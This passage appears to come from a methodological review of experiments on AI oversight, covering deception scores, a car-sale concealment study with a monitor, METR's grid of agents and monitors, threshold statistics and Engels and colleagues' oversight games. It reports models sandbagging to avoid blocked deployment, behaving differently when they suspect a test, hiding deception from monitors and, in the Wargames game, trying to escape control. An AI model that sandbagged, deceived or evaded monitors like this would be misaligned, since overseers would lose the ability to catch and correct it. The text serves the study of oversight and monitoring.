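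Chance could explain part of the rise. A stronger student knows the answers to more questions that its teacher can't answer, so more of the tax would fall on those questions by chance. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation with GPT-2-XL, their strongest GPT-2 model, as the teacher. The deception score grew faster than the share of questions that only the student knew. They concluded that growing knowledge explained only a limited part of the rise and that the main cause was probably a stronger tendency to deceive.

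This inference is weak. Suppose that a question only the student can answer is always three times as likely to be lost as any other question. If such questions grow from 10% to 20% of the total, the deception score rises from 25% to 43%. The score rises by 18 percentage points while the share of these questions rises by only 10, even though the student's tendencies haven't changed.

These questions might also be easier to lose for a simple reason. The teacher's labels are least certain, and most often wrong, on questions the teacher knows little about. A student trained on those labels may favor the right answer by only a narrow margin, so a slight influence from the conflicting goal is enough to change its answer. The lost questions would then be concentrated where the teacher is ignorant, even if the student didn't know what its teacher could check. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar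 ambiguity in the experiments without a conflict, where they couldn't separate active deception from the effect of bad labels. They regard comparing training with and without a conflict as a way to resolve it, but that comparison doesn't remove the difference in margins.

The deception score didn't fall when the researchers gave the student only the labels that were both correct and confident. This doesn't necessarily count against this explanation, because the filter also removes the questions that the teacher doesn't know. The student then learns nothing from the teacher about those questions, and its answers to them may be just as easy to overturn.

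The deception score therefore shows where a student's errors fall, but not why. To test whether the student was exploiting its supervisor's ignorance, an experimenter could provide equally good labels for every question and vary only which answers the supervisor could check. If the student then went wrong mainly on the questions its supervisor couldn't check, that would be much stronger evidence of deception. Yang and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, and they didn't compare pairs of models with the same capability gap at different levels of capability.

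Even if the strong model doesn't intend to deceive, this pattern is a problem for a weak overseer, because the overseer can't correct mistakes in its own blind spots. Yang and colleagues found that having the weak teacher first teach a model of intermediate strength, which then taught the strong one, lowered the score but didn't eliminate the problem.

### Selling a faulty car

*Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) made it clear that the strong model was supposed to deceive. One model offered another a used car for $12,600. The seller knew that the transmission was failing and would need replacing within months, at a cost of about $6,000, and was instructed not to reveal this. The buyer knew only the mileage, the asking price and a published valuation. In some conditions, a third model read the seller's reasoning and messages and warned the buyer whenever it found concealment.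 This monitor was a small Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

The study ran ten conditions of 100 negotiations each. The sellers were the same small Qwen model, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.6. The warnings clearly affected the buyers. When a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model bought from the largest Qwen model, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from about 8% to 41%. Telling the seller about the monitor raised that share to 56% but didn't stop the concealment. The monitor raised 109 flags when the seller had been told and 103 when it hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

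A higher flag count does not necessarily mean that a small model deceives more. The monitor flagged the smallest seller 179 times in 100 negotiations, and the larger sellers between 83 and 109 times. When the researchers checked 20 flags for each seller by hand, 13 of the small seller's flags were correct, compared with 18 for the large Qwen model and 19 for Kimi. The small model sometimes lost track of its role or became incoherent, and the monitor mistook some of this confusion for deceit. At a rate of 13 in 20, about 116 of its 179 flags would be correct, but the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about 77 to 147. The monitor may therefore not have correctly flagged the small seller any more often than the large ones.

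Coffey and colleagues suggest that larger models may have hidden their deception better, but their data can't show whether this is true. They checked only messages that the monitor had flagged, so nobody knows how many deceptive messages it missed. They also had no honest sellers for comparison, so the study gives neither a catch rate nor a false positive rate. A seller with few flagged messages could have deceived less, deceived more skilfully or sent fewer messages.

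The study does illustrate how an incompetent deceiver can distort the results of a paired test. If a model is too confused to carry out its role, flags on its runs are little evidence of how well the monitor detects deception. An experimenter who wants to include weak deceivers should first check that each one can understand the scenario, and leave out those that can't.

### Models that hold back

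A model is sandbagging when it deliberately performs below its ability. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, ran a test in which OpenAI's o3 model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the finished o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of these runs, compared with 1.7% at an earlier stage of its training. Unlike the models in Taylor and colleagues' contest, o3 had not been trained to underperform.

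Sandbagging can bias a paired test in either direction. A deceiver that holds back in the oversight game makes the overseer look too good, which is the dangerous error. If it holds back on the benchmarks instead, its capability score is too low. A true gap of 20 points might then appear as 15, and overseers would seem to do worse at a 15-point gap than they really do. If the model held back in both places, the two errors would partly cancel, but the experimenter couldn't tell which was larger.

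### Models that notice the test

Holding back is only one thing a model might do once it suspects a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that, over one experimental training run, the share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model never mentioned an alignment test during tests of capability. In this run at least, the suspicion was therefore more likely to distort an oversight game than the benchmarks that measure the capability gap. OpenAI later explained that the run was part of o3's training, before any safety training, and that more recent runs had shown similar increases in reasoning about grading and oversight.

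Some evidence suggests that this reasoning affects behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed passages about being tested and less common when they inserted such passages. But OpenAI found that, in many of the alignment tests, misbehaviour increased or stayed about as common during the training run in which awareness rose tenfold.

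An instruction to fool an overseer is a strong hint that the situation isn't real, and how the deceiver then behaves depends on what it thinks the test is for. If it thinks the test is a game, it may try as hard as it can, and perhaps take more risks than it would if getting caught had consequences. It may make only a token effort if it suspects a hidden test of its honesty.

Suppose an overseer catches 60% of wholehearted attempts to deceive it and 95% of half-hearted ones. If 2% of attempts are half-hearted, it catches 60.7% overall. If 20.6% are half-hearted, it catches 67.2%. The overseer seems to have improved by more than six points, although its skill and the deceiver's haven't changed.

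Innocent runs can also distort the test, because the monitor's threshold depends on them. If a model behaves more carefully than usual because it suspects a test, its innocent runs look less suspicious than ordinary work would. The threshold is then set too low, and the monitor will raise more false alarms in real use than the test would suggest. A monitor that reads the reasoning might also learn to treat any mention of a test as a sign of guilt, which wouldn't help it catch a deceiver in real use that believed its situation was genuine.

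These biases probably differ between model generations, which makes them a bigger problem for the relative-gap claim. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use, and the AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. A comparison between older and newer pairs will therefore probably mix a change in awareness with any real effect of level.

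Nobody has a direct measure of how often a model silently suspects a test. Counting the suspicions it mentions in its reasoning underestimates the rate if it leaves some out. Asking it directly, as Li and colleagues did, probably overestimates the rate, because a model may not consider whether it is being tested until asked. Their method also assumes that the model answers honestly, which they didn't test.

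Researchers can look inside open-weight models instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of the distinction in the internal activity of all six models it examined. In the Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, the signal was present before fine-tuning, grew during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed stable. Fine-tuning a model to deceive better might therefore also make it better at recognising the test, which is a reason to check it for awareness again afterwards.

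The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests. Measures of evaluation awareness also sometimes disagree. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found that the model mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors, while another set of tests suggested the opposite.

The obvious remedy is to make the test more realistic, but this is slow. Hobbhahn says that convincing the model that the scenario is real has become a separate phase of building a test, and that realism alone may not be enough because models hold false beliefs. One of OpenAI's o4-mini models refused to believe that the successor described in a scenario existed, and his team had to change the whole set-up. An easier precaution is to report the catch rate separately for runs in which the model shows suspicion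 and runs in which it doesn't. Similar rates would be reassuring, although some of the apparently unsuspecting models might have been suspicious without showing it.

No method guarantees that the strong model will try its hardest to deceive, so some experimenters compensate by giving it advantages that a real deceiver might not have. The objection is that nobody knows how large these advantages should be. They might cover only half of the model's shortfall or exceed it several times over. Redwood Research replies that the abilities in question are very hard to measure, and that a safeguard that holds against an opponent with these advantages should also hold against one without them.

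The reply is reasonable for a developer deciding whether one safeguard is strong enough. It doesn't help much with comparing pairs, because the same allowance might raise a weak deceiver's rating by 150 Elo points and barely change the rating of a strong one that could have managed without it. An experimenter testing the relative-gap claim should therefore run each pair both with and without the allowance.

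## Running the pairs and scoring them

Small faults in scoring can look just like effects of the capability gap. METR's January 2026 prototype is a good example because METR tested many pairs in the same way and documented its own errors. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the long-term aim as finding scaling laws for automated monitors, meaning regular relations between capability and results. A developer could use such laws to work out how much weaker, and therefore cheaper, a monitor can safely be than the model it watches.

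### The tasks and the grid

All six main tasks come from HCAST, the collection of software tasks that METR uses for most of its time-horizon measurements. The shortest, finding the Austrian vote count, takes a person about two minutes, and identifying a molecule from laboratory data takes about 16. METR's table lists the longest, a machine-learning exercise, at 480 minutes, although the text gives four hours as the maximum. The other three are versions of one puzzle, in which the agent must get a small language model to reveal a secret, so the experiment has only four distinct kinds of main task. Eight of the nine side tasks would take a person three minutes or less, and the ninth, a mathematics puzzle, would take about two hours.

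METR paired models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 in a grid, so that each agent was tested against many monitors and each monitor against many agents. Because the same suspicion score can mean different things from different monitors, METR set a separate threshold for each pair, at a 5% false positive rate. In one pairing with GPT-5 as the monitor, the threshold was only 0.12, a score that another monitor might give to most innocent runs.

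### What the grid showed

Stronger monitors caught more of any given agent's runs, and stronger agents got more past any given monitor. When the monitors couldn't read the agents' reasoning, the percent uncaught, which counts only completed side tasks, rose with the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's. The pattern was less clear for runs with visible reasoning, where METR had less data.

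The link with the ratio sounds like good evidence for the relative-gap claim, but the grid would produce a similar link under the rival claim. Let x be the logarithm of the agent's horizon and y the logarithm of the monitor's. Suppose that

log-odds of a run going uncaught = c + n·x − m·y,

where n and m describe how much each model's capability matters and c is a constant. As with the slopes in Engels and colleagues' games, the relative-gap claim requires n = m. If x and y vary independently and by the same amount, as they do in a full grid where the same models play both roles, the correlation between these log-odds and the log of the ratio is

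(n + m) / √(2(n² + m²)).

This equals 1 when the slopes are equal and 0.95 when n is 1 and m is 0.5, a difference that can't be distinguished in data as noisy as METR's. But with those unequal slopes, if both horizons grew eightfold, the odds of a run going uncaught would be multiplied by √8, or about 2.8, which would raise an uncaught rate of 30% to 55%.

Letting monitors read GPT-5's reasoning raised their average catch rate from 52% to 80%, according to figures METR corrected on 23 July 2026. The opening summary of METR's post still gives an older estimate of the effect that is almost twice as large. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corrected average rose only from 72% to 78%, but monitors saw a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text.

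The GPT-5 comparison has weaknesses. Only OpenAI's models monitored the runs with visible reasoning, and those runs covered only some of the main tasks, so the two averages may not come from the same monitors and tasks. The average also weights weak and strong monitors equally. Still, going from 52% to 80% is worth about 227 Elo points, which is too much to ignore when comparing pairs. An experimenter should therefore show the reasoning to the monitor in every pair or in none.

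### Pairs with nearly equal time horizons

A chart in an appendix to METR's post comes closer to testing the relative-gap claim. It shows the percent uncaught for pairs whose time horizons are within 10% of each other, without access to reasoning. The gap is close to zero for all these pairs, but their level varies. In the formula above, x and y are then almost equal, so it reduces to roughly c + (n − m)·x. If the relative-gap claim is right, the percent uncaught should be the same at every level, apart from noise. A steady rise or fall with level would count against the claim.

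METR sensibly draws no conclusion from the chart, which has too little data to support one. If the estimate for each pair is uncertain by 10 points in either direction, the difference between two pairs is uncertain by about 14 points. A rise in the share of uncaught runs from 30% for an older pair to 40% for a newer one would then be indistinguishable from chance. Some estimates in the experiment are uncertain by much more than 10 points.

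The 10% limit also requires more precision than the measurements have. Time horizon estimates can be off by about a factor of two, so two models with apparently equal horizons may have quite different true horizons. The ratio is certain only when the same model plays both roles. But experiments by Goel and colleagues suggest that a model reading its own work may have the same blind spots as the agent, so these pairs may not be typical.

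The percent uncaught can also stay the same when the monitor's performance changes. Suppose a weak agent completes half its side tasks and an equally weak monitor catches 40% of those successes, so the percent uncaught is 30%. In a stronger pair, the agent completes 90% of its side tasks and the monitor catches two-thirds of the successes. The percent uncaught is again 30%, although the monitor's catch rate on successful attempts is 27 points higher.

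Old and new pairs also differ in whether the agent can reason in text that the monitor doesn't see. Older models without this ability have to do all their thinking in visible output. METR notes that this handicaps the older agents, several of which mentioned the side task in their output. If the percent uncaught rose with level, the cause might be the switch to hidden reasoning rather than the level itself.

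A better version of the chart would use only successful side tasks and only reasoning models, with several pairs at each level. It would also need some pairs with a wide gap between deceiver and overseer, because developers plan to use overseers well below the deceiver's level, and results at a ratio of one to one may not apply to such pairs.

### Six runs that set the threshold

Six of the 120 innocent runs exceed the threshold, a false positive rate of exactly 5%, but the rate on new runs will probably differ. Tong, Feng and Li simulated this way of setting a threshold 1,000 times in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), and only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate below the intended limit.

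They also give a formula for the risk. If r of n innocent runs score above the threshold, the probability that the true false positive rate exceeds a limit α is at most

Σ C(n, i) · αⁱ · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to r,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. With 120 runs, six of them above the threshold and a limit of 5%, the result is 61%. To reduce the risk to 5%, the experimenter would have to choose a threshold that only one of the 120 runs exceeds. With fewer than 59 innocent runs, even a threshold above every innocent score would not be enough.

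The same formula shows how far the true false positive rate might be from 5%. If the runs are independent, the rate has a 90% chance of being between about 2.8% and 9.6%. Suppose the suspicion scores of innocent and deceptive runs follow two bell curves of equal width, and the monitor catches 70% of deceptive runs when the true false positive rate is 5%. It would catch 60% at a rate of 2.8% and 81% at 9.6%. Two equally good monitors facing equally good agents could therefore have measured catch rates about 20 points apart because of a few innocent runs.

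Real scores can be spread less evenly than a bell curve, which makes the problem worse. If many deceptive runs have scores between two neighbouring innocent scores, a single innocent run can determine whether the monitor catches all of those deceptive runs or none. METR's 95% intervals were at most about 10 points wide when it kept the threshold fixed, but some were about 50 points wide when it also allowed for uncertainty in the threshold. An interval that wide, such as 25% to 75%, would be useless for comparing a pair with its successor.

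More innocent runs would make these estimates more precise, and they are easier to collect than deceptive ones because nobody has to get the agent to deceive. With 1,000 innocent runs and 50 above the threshold, the actual false positive rate would probably be between 4% and 6.3%, and the catch rate in the example would be between 66% and 74%.

METR chose a false positive rate of 5% partly because a lower rate would have required more innocent runs. At 1%, the threshold would have depended on a single run out of 120. But daily use may need a much lower rate, and results at 5% may not carry over. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) reports a separate test in which the best monitors caught about 80% to 90% of the runs where agents cheated or deliberately underperformed, also at a false positive rate of 5%. METR added that monitors still had much room for improvement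 where very few false alarms were acceptable.

### Many runs on few tasks

These calculations assume the runs are independent, but runs on the same main task tend to look alike. If one innocent run on the machine-learning exercise gets a high suspicion score from a monitor, others on that exercise probably will too, so all six runs above the threshold might come from one task.

Statisticians call a group of related results a cluster. If each cluster contains k runs and the correlation between runs in the same cluster is ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (k − 1)·ρ times what it would be for independent runs. Suppose the 120 innocent runs are divided equally among the six main tasks, giving 20 runs per task, and the correlation within each task is 0.2. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large, so the 120 runs contain about as much information as 25 independent ones.

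Real tests of language models can show effects of this size. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared standard errors with and without a correction for clusters. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times as large. Repeating the same tasks reduces the variance only up to a limit. In one of his examples, where question difficulty is uniformly distributed, answering each question twice reduces the variance by a third, but repetition can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, so any further reduction requires new questions.

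METR calculated its intervals by bootstrapping: drawing many new samples at random from the existing runs and checking how much the result changes. It drew individual runs, not whole tasks, and notes that the method doesn't directly account for the choice of side tasks. The intervals are therefore a reasonable guide to what would happen if someone repeated the experiment with the same tasks, but they probably understate the uncertainty about different tasks, which is what a developer needs to know.

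The usual error bars can be unreliable in small samples, even when runs are independent. They rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked these error bars on simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did badly in small samples.

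The failure is clearest when a monitor catches every run. If it catches 50 out of 50, both methods give an interval of zero width, as though the catch rate were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single rate, runs from about 93% to 100%. Some of METR's intervals had zero width when it kept the threshold fixed. For clustered data, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, because corrections like Miller's also give intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters, as in an experiment with six main tasks.

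For the same number of runs, the grid design can measure the effect of a stronger monitor more precisely than the effect of a stronger agent. When two monitors read the same runs, an experimenter can compare their verdicts run by run, which largely cancels out the luck of having easy or hard runs. If each monitor's catch rate has a standard error of 6 points, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 8.5 points when they are treated as unrelated. If the verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula for paired results reduces this to 6 points. Two agents never produce the same transcripts, so their results can only be matched task by task.

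### Transcripts that are too long to read

Some transcripts in METR's experiment exceeded the context length of some monitors, which is the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. METR gave these cases a suspicion score of 0. This happened on 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7% for DeepSeek R1, and less than 4% for every other monitor.

Suppose GPT-3.5 Turbo would catch 60% of the deceptive runs that it can read. Out of 100 deceptive runs, 23 are too long for it to read and count as misses. It catches 60% of the other 77, so its overall catch rate is about 46%. A second monitor that is equally good at recognising deception but can read every transcript would catch 60%. On the Elo scale, GPT-3.5 Turbo would appear almost 100 points weaker.

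Over-long innocent runs offset a small part of the loss. If 28 of 120 innocent runs also receive a score of 0, the six runs above the threshold come from the remaining 92. The threshold is therefore low enough to flag 6.5% of the innocent runs that the monitor can read, instead of 5%, and it catches a few more deceptive runs.

The error distorts the whole trend because it mostly affects old, weak monitors, which tend to have short context lengths. This makes newer monitors seem to gain more from their extra capability than they do, so the slope m in the formula is too steep. Most of the over-long transcripts came from two strong agents, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with visible reasoning. The error is therefore largest where the gap between agent and monitor is widest, and it can make the ratio of time horizons seem more important than it is. METR warns that its trend for visible reasoning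 might change significantly once it fixes the problem.

METR also calculated results using only the runs that every monitor could read. This compares the monitors on the same runs, but it leaves out the longest ones, which METR suspects are harder to monitor. The results are therefore fair to GPT-3.5 Turbo but probably overstate how well monitors perform in general.

METR plans to handle long transcripts by splitting them into pieces. Splitting requires a new threshold, because each piece is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor flags 5% of innocent pieces and each run has five independent pieces, it flags about 23% of innocent runs. An experimenter should therefore combine the scores of each run's pieces and set the threshold on the combined score.

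Splitting a transcript may be useful even when it fits in the context window. *Classifier context rot* found that recent frontier models miss dangerous actions more often in very long transcripts than in short ones. The effect differs between monitors. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on transcripts of 2 to 64 turns, and two that were nearly perfect on short transcripts did barely better than chance on long ones. A pair's catch rate may therefore not hold for longer tasks, which more capable agents usually take on.

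### Refusals and weak attempts

Refusals can make an agent look worse or better at deception, depending on how the experimenter scores them. In METR's experiment, o3-pro refused most often. It almost always refused the two side tasks that involved a security hole or a tool for finding such holes. A refused side task can't count as uncaught, so refusing two of the nine side tasks limits the percent uncaught to 78%. If 45% of the agent's other runs went uncaught, its overall figure would be 35%.

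METR also reports results for successful side tasks alone, which partly controls for refusals. But an agent that refuses some tasks is then scored on a different mix of tasks from one that attempts them all. The conspicuous side tasks are the easiest to catch, and GPT-5 as a monitor caught nearly every successful run on one that o3-pro refused. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of successful runs on two conspicuous side tasks and 40% on the other seven. It would catch 52% of successful runs by an agent that completes all nine equally often, but only 40% of those by an equally skilled agent that refuses the two conspicuous tasks. The second agent would therefore appear to be the better deceiver.

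An agent that can't do the two-hour puzzle benefits in the same way, because that puzzle is also easy for GPT-5 to catch. The remedy is to calculate a catch rate for each side task, then average these rates with the same weights for every agent. If some agents never complete a task, the comparison should leave that task out for every agent.

Reweighting cannot correct for weak attempts. Only a small minority of runs showed any considered strategy, and even GPT-5 often behaved suspiciously. METR thinks better elicitation might substantially improve the agents' results and change the trends.

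The monitors could also have done better. They often described the suspicious behaviour correctly in their reviews but scored it below the threshold. On some side tasks, the transcript contained so little evidence that METR doubted whether even a very capable monitor should be expected to flag the run. Treating all these misses alike makes the capability gap seem more important than it is. A more capable monitor might recognise behaviour that a weaker one overlooks, but a monitor that already describes the behaviour may only need better instructions, and one that never received the whole transcript needs enough space to fit it. An experimenter can separate these cases by reading a sample of the missed runs alongside the monitor's reviews.

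## When the gap alone decides the result

A grid of catch rates covers only tested pairs. To predict the result for a later pair, a developer needs a rule that relates results to capability. METR suggested a simple rule in its prototype, based on the ratio of two time horizons. Engels and colleagues fitted a more detailed rule to four oversight games, and their results are directly relevant to the relative-gap claim.

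### Two ratings for each model

The researchers tested 14 models, from Llama 3.2-3B, with a Chatbot Arena rating of 1103, to a version of GPT-4o rated 1377. At that gap, GPT-4o should win about 83% of the votes when visitors to the site compare the two. Nearly every model played both roles in each game, against every other model and against itself. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Haiku, which often refused to play one of the games, and Gemini Pro, which was no longer available when the researchers ran another. A full grid of results has 196 pairings, and each cell holds the share of games the overseer won.

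The researchers then replaced each grid with 28 domain Elo ratings, giving each model one rating as deceiver and one as overseer. A model needs both because it may be good at spotting a liar but bad at lying. The Elo formula converts a deceiver's rating and an overseer's rating into a predicted win rate, and a computer searches for the ratings whose predictions best fit the whole grid. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to all 28 would not change any prediction.

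Reducing 196 results to 28 ratings loses some information, because the formula assumes that a strong overseer is strong against every deceiver. A single rating can't capture an overseer sharing its blind spots with one particular deceiver, which Goel and colleagues' work suggests might happen.

### From general capability to skill in a game

The ratings describe only models that have played. To extend them to other models, Engels and colleagues related domain Elo to general Elo, for which they used the Arena rating. They expected three phases. A model below some level of general capability can't really play the game, so small improvements don't help it. Above that level, skill in the game rises with general capability. Eventually the model plays as well as the game allows, and further capability adds nothing. If g is a model's general Elo, its domain Elo E is

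E = E₁ when g is at most g₁,

E = E₁ + s·(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂,

E = E₂ when g is at least g₂.

E₁ is the floor, E₂ is the ceiling, and s is the slope between them.

The models in an experiment may not cover all three phases. The researchers therefore fitted four versions of the curve to each set of ratings: a straight line, a line with a floor, a line with a ceiling, and a line with both. They chose between these with the Akaike information criterion,

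AIC = 2·(k − ln L),

where k is the number of values the fit is free to adjust (2, 3, 3 and 4 for the four versions) and L is the probability of the data under the best fit of that version. The version with the lowest AIC wins. Each extra value adds 2 to the score, so adding a plateau pays off only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. This is a sensible guard against mistaking noise for a plateau. But it can't reveal a ceiling that lies above the most capable model tested, and with 14 models, a plateau at either end may depend on two or three of them.

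The researchers checked the three-phase curve with a counting game unrelated to oversight. Two players count to 21, taking turns saying the next one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then ending their next turns on 6, 11 and 16. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other.

All three phases appeared. The weakest models' programs often broke the rules, and their ratings were flat. For models in the middle, ratings rose in a roughly straight line. The strongest models' programs played perfectly, so their ratings levelled off, with first players rated above second players. A few models with low general Elo did not fit the pattern. The researchers thought these models' Arena ratings might reflect how much people liked their answers rather than how capable they were.

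The counting game is a fair test of the curve's shape because it was certain to have a floor and a ceiling. But a developer can't use it to find the ceiling in an oversight game, for which nobody knows the perfect strategy.

### The equal-slopes condition

Between the floor and the ceiling, the deceiver's advantage in domain Elo is

D − O = c + n·Δ + (n − m)·g,

where c is a constant of the game, Δ is the gap, g is the overseer's general Elo, and n and m are the slopes of the deceiver and the overseer. Engels and colleagues don't state the condition that follows from this, which is that the gap alone is enough only if the slopes are equal.

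Small differences in slope take longer to matter than large ones. For a pair that starts at even odds, the table gives the overseer's chance of winning after both models gain the same amount of general Elo:

| Deceiver's slope minus overseer's | Both models gain 100 points | Both gain 400 | Both gain 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 24% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 44% | 36% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
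| −0.1 | 51% | 56% | 64% |
| −0.5 | 57% | 76% | 95% |

No realistic experiment could detect the change from 50% to 49% in the second row. So if a developer finds no effect of level among today's models, the relative-gap claim may be accurate enough for the next generation and badly wrong a few generations later.

Plateaus can make the claim false even when the slopes are equal. Suppose both slopes are 1, the overseer is at 1100, the deceiver is at 1300, and each wins half the games. Deceivers in this game stop improving at 1400. If both models gain 400 points of general Elo, the overseer gains 400 points in the game but the deceiver gains only 100, so the overseer's chance of winning rises to 85%. If instead only the overseer had a ceiling, at 1200, its chance would fall to 15%. Once both models reach their ceilings, neither the gap nor the level affects the result. In the counting game,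 a perfect first player beats a perfect second player however far apart the two models are in general capability.

The claim that only the gap matters also depends on the scale, so it is incomplete unless it names one. In a hypothetical game, both slopes are 1 on the Arena scale and equally capable models win equally often. If 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index are worth 100 Arena points among weaker models and 50 among stronger ones, a 10-point index gap gives the overseer a 36% chance of winning in a weaker pair and a 43% chance in a stronger pair. The gap alone therefore decides the result on the Arena scale but not on the index.

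### How the four games compare with the condition

In Mafia, one copy of the deceiver plays against five copies of the overseer. Each night the deceiver secretly removes a player, and each day the remaining players discuss who the deceiver might be and vote to remove a suspect. Both roles improved roughly in line with general Elo, but overseers improved faster, perhaps partly because an improvement in the overseer benefits five players. Engels and colleagues tried only this arrangement and point out that more deceivers or extra roles, such as a police officer, could change the slopes.

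In Debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge picks the winner without seeing the source material. The debaters count as the deceiver and the judge as the overseer. The questions came from four collections, 20 from each. Judges performed better as their general Elo rose, while debaters' performance stayed roughly level on all four collections. This is probably because one debater argues for the right answer, so a more capable debating model strengthens the true case as well as the false one.

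This result is a bigger problem for the relative-gap claim than a small difference in slopes would be. If n is zero, the formula reduces to

D − O = c − m·g,

and the gap disappears. The judge's own capability then determines the result, and a judge does as well against a far stronger debater as against a slightly stronger one. A developer who carried a result forward to a later pair with the same gap would be matching the one quantity that didn't matter.

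The code-review game is the only one in which deceivers gained faster than overseers. The game uses 225 competition-level problems. The deceiver tries to plant a hidden fault in a program, and the overseer judges whether the program contains one. The deceiver loses if its attempt doesn't work, even if the overseer would have missed it. Stronger models produced more working attempts, but these were no more likely to get past the overseer than weaker models' working attempts.

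This can produce a steep slope. Suppose, for example, that 30% of working attempts escape the overseer, whatever the deceiver's capability. If a weak deceiver's attempts work 20% of the time and a stronger one's work 60% of the time, their win rates are 6% and 18%. The stronger model's domain Elo is then about 215 points higher, although it is no better at escaping the overseer. Even a deceiver whose attempts always work would win only 30% of the time, which would put its domain Elo only about 116 points above the stronger model's. Extending the straight line beyond that would greatly exaggerate the threat.

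Models stronger than those in the experiment might, however, be able to write less conspicuous faults, so developers should not assume that stronger models will never become subtler. The safest reading is that the code-review slope reflects two abilities combined, which an experimenter should measure separately, as with the two parts of METR's percent uncaught.

The researchers designed Wargames to simulate a crisis at a fictional AI company. The deceiver plays an AI system trying to escape control, the overseer tries to contain it, and another model narrates the events. Performance in both roles improved with general Elo, but it improved faster for overseers than for deceivers.

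None of the four games fits the equal-slopes condition. At a constant gap, the fitted lines predict that oversight becomes easier as models improve in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, and harder in the code-review game. The size of these changes is less certain, because each line rests on only 13 or 14 models and the researchers chose its shape separately for each role. That procedure can show whether one line has a plateau, but it doesn't test whether two lines have different slopes. The difference is clearest in Debate, where one line rises and the other is flat.

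### Splitting a wide gap into steps

If a wide gap makes oversight difficult, a developer could try to cross it in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, and so on up to the model the developer wants to use. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Smaller gaps make oversight easier at each stage, but they require more stages, and every stage has to succeed.

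Let G be the difference in general Elo between the first overseer and the final deceiver, and let A be the final deceiver's advantage over that overseer in domain Elo. If both slopes are 1 and the developer splits the gap into r equal steps, the deceiver's advantage in each step is A − G + G/r. The chance that all the steps succeed is

[1 + 10^((A − G + G/r)/400)]^(−r).

With a general gap of 400 and a domain gap of 0, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each deceiver is 200 points weaker than its overseer in the game, so each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, each step succeeds 82% of the time and all three succeed 56% of the time, so two steps are best.

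The example favours the overseer, because with a general gap of 400 and a domain gap of 0, a deceiver with the same general Elo as the overseer would be 400 points weaker in the game. Without that advantage, splitting the gap into steps lowers the overseer's chance of success. When equally capable models are evenly matched in the game, an overseer facing a 400-point gap has a 9% chance of success with one step, 6% with two and 3% with three. The researchers prove that one step is always best in this case. In games that strongly favour the overseer, they find that the best number of steps approaches G·ln(10)/400, where G is the general gap, or about one step for every 174 points.

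Each step of such a chain has the same gap between deceiver and overseer as the step before, but at a higher level, so a developer who assumes that every step is equally safe is relying on the relative-gap claim. In the two-step example, suppose the first step still succeeds 76% of the time but the deceiver's slope exceeds the overseer's by 0.5. The second pair is 200 points higher, so its deceiver gains 100 points of domain Elo relative to its overseer. The second step then succeeds only 64% of the time, and the chain's chance of success falls from 58% to 49%. If the overseer's slope is greater by 0.5 instead, the chain's chance rises to about 65%.

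The fitted games behave the same way. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps keeps rising as the total gap widens, because later overseers do better against their deceivers. In the code-review game, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps. Beyond that range a single step is best, because strong deceivers have an advantage over overseers of their own level and extra steps only add chances to fail.

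The researchers tested single steps, not chains of them. They acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another, in which case errors could build up and a chain's chance of success would not simply be the product of the chances for each step. A more basic difficulty is that catching a deceiver every time doesn't make it trustworthy enough to oversee the next model. The developer would first have to make the deceiver trustworthy, for example by retraining it, and the games don't measure whether that works.

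### The estimates at 400 points

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines and the best number of steps for each game to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger than the first overseer. The estimates were 9.4% for Wargames, 10.0% for the code-review game, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for Debate.

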